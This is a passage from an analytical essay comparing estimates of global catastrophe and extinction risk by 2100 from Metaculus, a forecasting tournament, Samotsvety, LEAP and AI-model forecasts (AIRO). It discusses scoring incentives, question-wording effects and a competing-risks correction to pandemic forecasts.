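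The shares need not sum to 100%, because different people answered each question and one century could contain two catastrophes. A commenter makes the second point on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' creator.

### Why Metaculus is so far above the tournament

Metaculus gives 35%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9% and its experts 20%. The difference in wording can't explain Metaculus's higher figure, because its question is harder to satisfy. It concerns the net change in population, whereas the tournament's question concerned deaths. The world has about 130 million births and 60 million deaths a year, so its population normally grows by about 4% in five years. A disaster today would have to kill about 14% of humanity to leave the population 10% smaller, unless births also fell. Low fertility alone couldn't cause a 10% fall in five years, because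 even with no births, ordinary deaths would shrink today's population by only about 4%.

The remaining difference is in the participants and how they answer. The tournament recruited people and had them argue for months. Metaculus users choose their own questions, and people who expect a catastrophe may be more inclined to answer questions about one. Metaculus forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, the middle half ran from 10% to 60%, so about a quarter of the forecasters gave estimates close to or below those of the tournament's superforecasters.

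Metaculus has also published a second aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with better track records. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the two aggregates on the chance that the population falls by more than 95% by 2100. The community predictions on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance, and the weighted predictions implied 3.66%. If the same pattern holds for smaller catastrophes, much of the gap between Metaculus and the tournament comes from forecasters with weaker records. But those records come from short-range questions, so they are only modest evidence of how well someone can forecast to 2100.

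The site also displays the current community prediction beside the box for entering a new one. Someone without a firm view can enter a number close to it, so the 413 forecasts contain much less information than 413 independent judgements would. The tournament's participants, by contrast, made their first forecasts alone.

### Extinction and near-extinction

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posed one of Metaculus's most popular questions, with about 1,800 forecasters. The answer was 2% in March 2024 and 1% in October 2025, the same as the tournament superforecasters' median. Metaculus users thus expect far more catastrophes than the superforecasters did, but no more extinctions.

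The two Metaculus answers are compatible if nearly all catastrophes leave survivors. Forecasts on the other Ragnarök questions can be used to check this roughly. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying 35% by 25% and then by 22% gives a 1.9% chance of near-extinction by AI. Adding the results of the same calculation for nuclear war, climate change and "other risks" brings the total to about 4%. Forecasters also gave a 22% chance of extinction if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of today's. Multiplying 4% by 22% gives a 0.9% chance of extinction, close to the direct forecast of 1%.

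The agreement is partly luck. The Metaculus forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity was 68% in October 2024. It fell to 45% by December, although only 15 more people had taken part, and to 22% within a year of the October forecast. With the October figures, AI alone would have given a 7.5% chance of near-extinction. The fall shows how far a few hundred volunteers can move an estimate on a question whose answer nobody will learn for decades, but it is weak evidence about the danger itself.

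### Growth after AGI

Metaculus users are much more likely than economists to expect explosive growth. In December 2024, on the question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, they gave a 59% chance of growth of at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. Both the threshold and the probability are higher than in most of the surveys above. Multiplying this 59% by LEAP's 80% chance of AGI gives about a 47% chance of explosive growth this century. If explosive growth and non-biological catastrophe, which has a 27% chance, are treated as independent, the chance that at least one happens by 2100 is just over 60%.

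Forecasts on two smaller Metaculus questions are hard to reconcile. The 63 forecasters on *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) put the first year in which world output rises 25% above its previous peak at about four years after AGI. But the 32 forecasters on *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) gave a median of 9.4% for growth five years after AGI, and only a quarter expected more than 23%. Growth could surge and then drop back, but more likely the two groups have different views.

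*Transformative AI Date* (will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett, 2023) is a forecasting question directly about when transformative AI will arrive, so it doesn't rely on a link between AGI and growth. In February 2026, the median forecast from 169 people was May 2040. A 50% chance within about 14 years corresponds to a yearly hazard of nearly 5%, more than twice Clancy's total for all kinds of exit.

### The incentive problem

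Forecasting platforms normally reward accuracy, but they can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the points. Someone who believes humanity has a 20% chance of dying out by 2100 can collect points only if it survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore answer 0%, whatever they believe.

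The distortion is weaker for catastrophes with survivors. Suppose the same person gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe and thinks they would have a 50% chance of surviving it. They then see a 10% chance of being scored after a catastrophe and an 80% chance of being scored without one, so they would expect to earn the most points by forecasting 10/90, or 11%, rather than 20%. This may be one reason for the large gap between Metaculus's forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, but only if forecasters think quite hard about points they will receive in 2100.

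Most forecasters will be dead by 2100, and nobody gains by researching the question or correcting a silly answer. Betting with real money would help only a little. If a market prices extinction by 2100 at 5%, a trader who is certain it won't happen must tie up 95 cents for 74 years to earn 5 cents. At 3% interest, the same 95 cents would grow to about $8.50 over that time.

A play-money market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, offers a way round the first difficulty. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on the probability that people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. A high forecast can therefore win even if humanity survives. But forecasters must still wait until 2100, and the experts may take their own survival as evidence that the danger was small. The 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring pays out much sooner,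 but it rewards people for predicting opinions instead of events.

### Samotsvety's ten-year estimates

Shorter deadlines avoid some of these problems. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong competitive record, estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. The group called these events "potential precursors" of existential risk. Seven members took part, though only three to six answered most questions.

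For asteroids, volcanoes and solar storms, the group built simple models from historical frequencies. For everything that needed more judgement, it took the *geometric mean of the odds* of its members' estimates. It converted each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplied the n members' odds together, took the nth root, and converted the result back to a probability. On AI, six members answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The ordinary average of these answers is 17% and the median is 13%, but the geometric mean gives 9.7%, because a very low answer moves the result as much as a very high one.

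| Cause of over a million deaths in a year | Lowest | Highest | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Natural pandemic | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Something not on the list | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| Third world war | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| AI | 1% | 40% | 9.7% |
| Climate change | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Biological weapons | 2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The combined figures for war and world war follow from the members' listed answers. Samotsvety's own summary has 23% and 12%.

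One member reached 40% for AI by combining three estimates. This forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40%. Another member reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range that was wider than the fortyfold difference between the group's lowest and highest answers.

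The rows for war, AI and climate change are relevant to a non-biological exit, but none measures its probability, because a million deaths is far too low a threshold, as it was in the MIT study. The forecast of a third world war comes closest, since members who discussed its scale had at least 10 million deaths in mind. But the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons only about a 0.5% chance per decade of killing a tenth of humanity. If both groups are right, perhaps one such world war in thirty would kill that large a share.

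The rows can't be added together either, because Samotsvety counts an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war under all three headings. The seemingly non-biological rows therefore include some biological risk. The group's forecasts also aren't independent of Metaculus, since members cited the site's forecasts for AI catastrophe, biological catastrophe and war between the United States and China when explaining their own.

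### AIRO

The newest estimates come from AI models. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which publishes forecasts by four leading language models. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute then takes the unweighted median of their probabilities.

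To choose the models, the institute uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, and takes the four highest scorers with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO uses the same 10% threshold for catastrophe as the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave these first results:

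| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Both figures for 2100 are about twice those of LEAP's experts. Using Clancy's formula to remove AI from the total leaves 7.6% for all other causes by 2100, including pandemics. In these forecasts AI accounts for most of the danger, whereas the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

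The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median, the average of the middle two estimates, was 6%. Since neither of those two can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was well below them.

AIRO also covers human disempowerment through AI, which could end the current regime without mass death, and a range of smaller harms. Deaths, illness or economic damage can meet the thresholds for these smaller harms, and AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. Like Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths, these thresholds don't measure exit from the current regime.

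### How much weight AIRO deserves

The case for AIRO rests on the models' forecasting record elsewhere. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark of forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's contest by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

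Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that ForecastBench compares ever-newer AI with superforecasts collected once, in 2024. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots competed in the same season.

A more awkward finding for AIRO concerns the benchmark's prediction-market questions, for which forecasters receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters' median. Parity between people and machines on those questions may therefore mean that they are equally good at staying close to a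 well-informed price, and no such price exists for the end of civilisation.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top forecasters on ordinary questions, though the leaders are usually specialised systems, with general models about six months behind. Alexander also identifies two weaknesses that are important here. The first is answering conditional questions. AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and the researchers Alexander consulted still think it is worse at them than top superforecasters. The second, which human forecasters share, is forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it had done so by November.

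AIRO depends on both skills. In September the models expected the top score on the capabilities index to reach 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the models tend to expect too little progress, their unconditional forecasts of AI risk are probably too low. But correcting for this relies on their conditional forecasts, which they are worst at making.

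*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes an experiment in which 241 models, without web access, answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. The explanations for 18% of the models' answers referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The study concludes that the models are probably averaging what humans have written, so their answers aren't 241 independent estimates.

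AIRO's four models come from only two companies and can look up the human surveys. Their forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 differ from the 5% that LEAP's experts gave in the latest survey, so the models evidently don't just copy it. They may have assessed the evidence better than LEAP's experts, or given more weight to more pessimistic sources. Either way, averaging AIRO with the tournament, LEAP and Metaculus counts some of the same human opinions twice.

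AIRO's weekly updates could still show how new events change the forecasts, but only if the same models make the forecasts each time, and AIRO replaces its models whenever better ones appear. In the experiment with 241 models, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. AIRO's headline estimate could therefore rise over the next few years even if a catastrophe had become no more likely.

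## How accurate the forecasts have been and how wording moves them

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but the 2022 tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the answers to these with what happened. It counts 172 questions in the full set, presumably treating each deadline as a separate question, since participants worked from a list of 59.

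### The short-range record

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields scored almost identically, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the tournament results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like ranking at the 3rd percentile.

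All the groups had trouble forecasting AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
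| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate, which helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were level.

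The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This improvement is mildly encouraging for estimates of exit risk, nearly all of which use medians.

But the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also correctly forecast civilisation's survival every year until the year it ended. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the chance of collapse or transformation.

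### Mathematics medals and economic growth

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the olympiad gold standard, and it did so within three years. Their 2.75% chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 may deserve no more trust, because someone who expects AI to advance at a familiar pace may, out of the same habit, expect the same of the economy.

Later forecasts have erred in the same direction. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Assuming a constant yearly hazard, that implies less than a 10% chance by November 2026, but AI had already substantially helped to solve one by then.

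The case for keeping the 2.75% is that a medal in mathematics is weak evidence about economic growth, and weaker still about catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 but still doubted that growth would explode. Raising that 75% to 100% would increase the 2.75% to only about 3.7%. The correction might need to be somewhat larger, because an earlier AGI would leave more of the century for growth to follow.

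The climate results also support this side of the argument. AI software advanced faster than forecast, while equipment that someone has to finance, build and connect fell far short of the forecasts. Explosive growth would require a great deal of such equipment.

The misjudged benchmarks discredit the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI would improve, but they are weak evidence about whether AGI would lead to explosive growth, and doubt about that link keeps the 2.75% estimate low. No resolved question has tested the link. World growth of about 3% a year doesn't test it either, because almost everyone expected that rate for this decade, including people who expect explosive growth in the 2040s.

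The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Experts or superforecasters?

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy favours the superforecasters over the experts at odds of 3 to 1, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Accuracy in predicting others' forecasts was then the only available measure of skill on long-range questions.

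The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, so the results don't support preferring low estimates on the grounds that good forecasters hold them. Skill may still matter, since 38 questions, many of them easy, may be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

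The superforecasters also have a record of accuracy on geopolitical questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks this is a fair reason to trust them in ordinary times, but he sees a case for deferring to specialists if a technology is changing so fast that only people at its frontier can follow it (interview by Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

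The AI results fit that second possibility. Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four reflect the same underlying progress, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence than as four. Someone who began with Clancy's odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters would then end up near even odds. This correction applies to forecasts of AI progress, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the pandemic forecasts, which were Clancy's main concern.

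The truth may not lie between the two groups' forecasts. Karger recalls three superforecasters who refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

### Accuracy over decades

Three years is a short test for a forecast that runs to 2100. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) ran the longest careful test, reported in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run.

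Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they did no better on border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. Expertise can therefore still improve forecasts decades ahead, but this depends on the subject, and neither of these subjects much resembles advanced AI.

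Tetlock and colleagues also worked out how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out by then. This makes track records harder to rely on here, because a single rare event of the kind that an estimate of exit risk covers could overturn a quarter of a century of scoring.

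Older predictions don't reliably show how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search for systematic checks of large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Writers usually pick a few famous hits or misses, depending on what they want to prove. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that the figures needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist, for example because an agency has stopped collecting them. AI forecasters don't have a longer track record. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that they matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that result also rests on questions that have already resolved.

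### Percentages and odds

People may give very different answers to the same question when its format changes. As part of the tournament project, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, which fall between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again with a different form. It showed them about ten reference probabilities, from a coin toss, through being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

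In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to *anchoring*, the tendency of uncertain guesses to stay close to a number the person has just seen or has in mind. The examples about lightning and presidents pull answers down, while percentages may pull them up because those people see in daily life are nearly always between 1% and 100%. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

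Most respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and took one from the way the question was asked. The lower answers should not be read as the true ones, revealed by better wording. Toby Ord puts the risk from an asteroid or comet alone, which scientists can estimate from physical records, at 1 in a million. That is already about fifteen times the public's figure for all causes together.

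The experiment did not cover experts who have thought about these risks for years, or superforecasters, who work with probabilities all the time. Both groups should be harder to sway, but wording does affect specialists' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year. AI Impacts later found the 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

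*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing odds of 1 in 500 and 1 in 700 may think the second is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number, and it recommends giving a statistic in more than one format. A respondent asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" could easily make the same mistake.

If better wording cut every extinction forecast almost to zero, Clancy's lower estimates of an exit by 2100 would fall from 3.65% to 2.75% for superforecasters and from 30.1% to 25% for experts. The remainder comes from the growth forecasts. The upper estimates could fall further because they also include catastrophe risk, and the public's answers about catastrophe dropped sharply under the new format too. Without any catastrophe risk, the upper estimates would fall from 11% to 2.75% for superforecasters and from 41.7% to 25% for experts. The superforecasters'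 2.75% for growth is itself small enough for the format to matter, and nobody in the tournament gave it as odds.

### Unpacking

People also give a higher total when a survey lists the ways an event can happen. If one group estimates the chance that a death is due to natural causes, and another separately estimates the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the second group's answers will usually add up to more. Psychologists call this *unpacking*. It happens partly because a list reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and partly because people are reluctant to put any item on a list at nearly zero. If people gave each of twenty independent causes a minimum answer of 1% without thinking about it, the implied chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%.

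The higher total is the better estimate if the list reminds people of real dangers, but the lower one is better if the list only gives them more boxes in which to write 1%.

The tournament's results don't show the effect, since the superforecasters' medians for separate causes sum to less than their totals. This is weak evidence against it, though, because participants could see both kinds of question and adjust their answers to one to fit the other. A proper test would ask one group the single question and a different group the list of separate causes.

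Every estimate of exit risk is a sum of separate estimates, and no survey has included the single question "What is the chance that the current regime ends by 2100?" A direct answer might well be lower than Clancy's sums. The MIT study is probably the survey most vulnerable to this kind of inflation, because it lists 24 separate AI risks.

### A forecast about a future vote

The launch report for LEAP, in November 2025, contained a different sort of wording error. Experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by then. The report presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the probability of "rapid" progress by 2030.

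A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. An analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of victory. Similarly, a LEAP forecaster might see a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP's scoring rule penalised the square of the error, so this forecaster's best answer would be the average expected share, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If the rule had penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 10%. Both answers differ from the 20% probability that readers wanted to know.

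Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal helped press the point with the institute. By early December the institute had reworded the report and its public summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to describe progress as rapid. The rewording could not repair the data, because nobody knows how many panellists had answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

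The institute sensibly asked about a vote of the panel because a vote produces a definite answer. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct question impossible to score. titotal suggested asking two questions, one to find out what people believe and another that can be scored.

The 80% used in the updated exit estimates comes from the later AGI question, which also depends on a future verdict by the panel. But this time the experts did give a probability, the chance that most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It differs from the chance of AGI only to the extent that the panel might judge wrongly.

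### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some critics reject these forecasts altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a probability of AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and estimates of plane crash risk rest on a century of flights, but there is no record of extinction by AI and no accepted model of it. On this view, taking the median of many hunches still produces a baseless number. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

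Even good data may not help forecasters much. titotal takes a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become steadily less frequent as the death toll rises, and extends that trend to the death of the whole human race. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, a figure titotal advises against taking seriously. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it ten-million-fold further. Forecasts about AI can't use even this method, because there is no trend to extend.

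People also influence each other's estimates. If a well-known thinker puts a new risk at 5%, others may settle near 5% out of deference, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform.

On the tournament's resolved questions, both experts and superforecasters easily beat the public, so Shendruk goes too far in writing that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. The objection is much stronger for 2100, where no such comparison exists and where the public gave much the same answers as the specialists until the format changed.

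Nor does scepticism about the numbers justify assuming that the risk is small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound:

Pr(event) = Pr(event | sound) × Pr(sound) + Pr(event | flawed) × Pr(flawed)

The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the total is 0.6%. That is five times their figure, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues regard an estimate as suspect when the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger than the probability it yields.

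titotal warns of the reverse error. In one of the essay's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption within 50 years at 5%, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance is a reason to doubt one's number, but it doesn't make 5% a neutral starting point. Everything depends on what one should believe if the argument fails. For Yellowstone that is still a very low number, since such eruptions are rare by any account. For AI it is the very thing in dispute.

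The main reply to the critics is that people have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either when they warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Karger makes a similar point about US congressional hearings on AI, where participants assume that the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state a figure that others could challenge.

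The reply applies directly to pandemic forecasts. Planners who refuse to estimate the chance that non-biological causes will end or transform civilisation before 2100, and read a forecast for that year as describing a world that carries on as before, are in effect setting that chance at zero, which none of the surveys supports.

But the reply supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because choosing between two policies only requires judging whether the probability is above or below the point at which the other policy becomes better. Even when a decision needs a specific number, a survey median isn't necessarily the right one. Beard and colleagues describe other methods, including simple models and fault trees, which break a disaster into the failures that would have to occur first, though each method has limits.

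Karger advises working through a decision using each group's forecasts to see whether the answer changes. Clancy's conclusion in favour of science holds under each group's forecasts only if pandemics can't end civilisation.

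## Combining with biorisk when one event can come first

A chance of exit is useful to pandemic planners only when combined with a pandemic forecast, and Clancy's way of combining them overstates the danger. The difficulty is that one event can happen first and prevent or change the other, a standard problem in medical statistics known as *competing risks*.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, imagine a population in which 15% of people have died of heart disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer. Someone who dies of heart disease at 50 cannot die of cancer at 58. Without heart disease, some of that 15% would have died of cancer by 60, so the observed 10% understates the share of people cancer would kill by that age on its own.

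If the two diseases kill independently and at steady rates, cancer alone would kill 10.9%. Leaving out the people who died of heart disease and dividing 10 by 85 gives 11.8%, which is too high because it ignores the years those people spent alive and at risk of cancer without dying of it.

Competing risks can also hide a trend. Deaths from heart disease in the United States fell steeply between 1973 and 2000, which left more people alive to get cancer. Over the same period, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer barely changed, from 198.7 per 100,000 to 198.6, and many people concluded that President Nixon's "war on cancer" had failed. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney allowed for the fall in deaths from heart disease, they found much larger improvements in cancer than earlier estimates had shown.

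### Dividing by the chance that the regime lasts

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. Clancy estimates the chance of such a pandemic if the current regime lasts until 2100 by dividing each group's forecast by that group's probability that it will last, which is about 70% for the experts and 96% for the superforecasters. With intermediate rounding, the results are 14.62% and 4.16%.

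The division leaves out pandemics that strike before an exit. Clancy reasons that "pandemics are impossible if we are extinct or experience transformative AI", which may be reasonable, but only for the years after an exit.

An example Clancy gives to justify the adjustment has the same flaw. A forecaster is certain of a pandemic every year while the regime lasts, and puts the chance of leaving the regime at 90% each year. According to Clancy, this forecaster would give only a 10% chance of a pandemic in a given year. That is true if the exit always comes before the pandemic. But if the pandemic is equally likely on any day of the year and the hazard of an exit is constant, the pandemic comes first 39% of the time.

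### Allowing for a pandemic before the exit

Pandemics and exits are *semi-competing* risks, a term that Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026) use in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* for cases where a non-fatal event can happen before a terminal one but not after it. The world can have a pandemic in 2040 and still leave the current regime in 2060. The chance of an exit therefore needs no correction, as long as a pandemic doesn't affect it, but the pandemic forecast has to be corrected for the chance that an exit comes first.

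The simplest correction assumes that both hazards are constant and independent. Let B be the total pandemic hazard over the period, meaning the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years, and let E be the same total for exits. The chance of a pandemic before any exit is then

forecast = B/(B + E) × (1 − e^−(B+E))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The part in the second pair of brackets is the chance that at least one of the two events happens by 2100. The fraction in front is the share of those cases in which the pandemic comes first. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend thinking about hazards in just this way: their sum determines when the first event happens, and their relative size determines which event it is.

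Once B is known, the chance of a pandemic in a world with no exit is 1 − e^−B. For the experts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Their chance of an exit is 30.1%, so 1 − e^−E = 0.301 and E = 0.358.
2. Their pandemic forecast is 10.25%. No simple rearrangement gives B, but trial and error gives 0.1295.
3. The corrected forecast is 1 − e^−0.1295, or 12.1%.

The same steps give 4.07% for superforecasters. Clancy does not make this correction, so these figures are a new calculation from Clancy's published inputs. Medical researchers use the same formula. For example, *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials* (Greene et al., 2020) uses it to calculate the underlying hazards from the proportions of patients who had an illness or died within a year.

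Division gives too high an answer because it ignores the years a world spends at risk of a pandemic before it exits. Clancy divides by 70%, the chance of reaching 2100 without an exit. But on the experts' figures, the world spends an average of 61 of the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, or 79% of the period, before either a pandemic or an exit has happened, and a first pandemic could strike at any time in those years. Clancy assumes that no world has a pandemic before it exits, but about 6% of the worlds that exit by 2100 do.

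Dividing the forecast by those 61 years gives a yearly hazard of 0.17%. Nabi and colleagues propose this measure for clinical trials, and it remains a meaningful average even if the hazard changes over time.

At the tournament's exit rates, the error has little effect on Clancy's conclusions. If the time of perils begins in 2037, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly chance of an engineered pandemic of about 0.53% by Clancy's method and 0.50% after the correction. The implied chance of a pandemic that causes extinction by 2100 falls more, from 1.43% to 1.19%. For the experts' view to justify a pause in science, humanity's future would then have to be worth about a fifth more than Clancy calculated. Clancy describes the adjustment as conservative because it raises the estimated danger. The correction lowers that estimate, so it slightly strengthens the case for science.

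Even the corrected figures could be too high, because they rest on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that no pandemic follows an exit. A society that had collapsed but not died out could still suffer one, and if the experts counted such cases, less of their forecast applies to the current regime. The second is that the experts allowed for exits. If they assumed business as usual, their forecasts need no correction.

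### Higher chances of an exit

The error grows quickly with the chance of an exit. Clancy discounts the benefits of science by 2% a year, which implies a 79% chance of an exit by 2100, and it would be more consistent to adjust the pandemic forecasts at the same rate. Division then raises the experts' 10.25% to 49%, while the formula gives 20%. For superforecasters, division gives 19% and the formula gives 8%.

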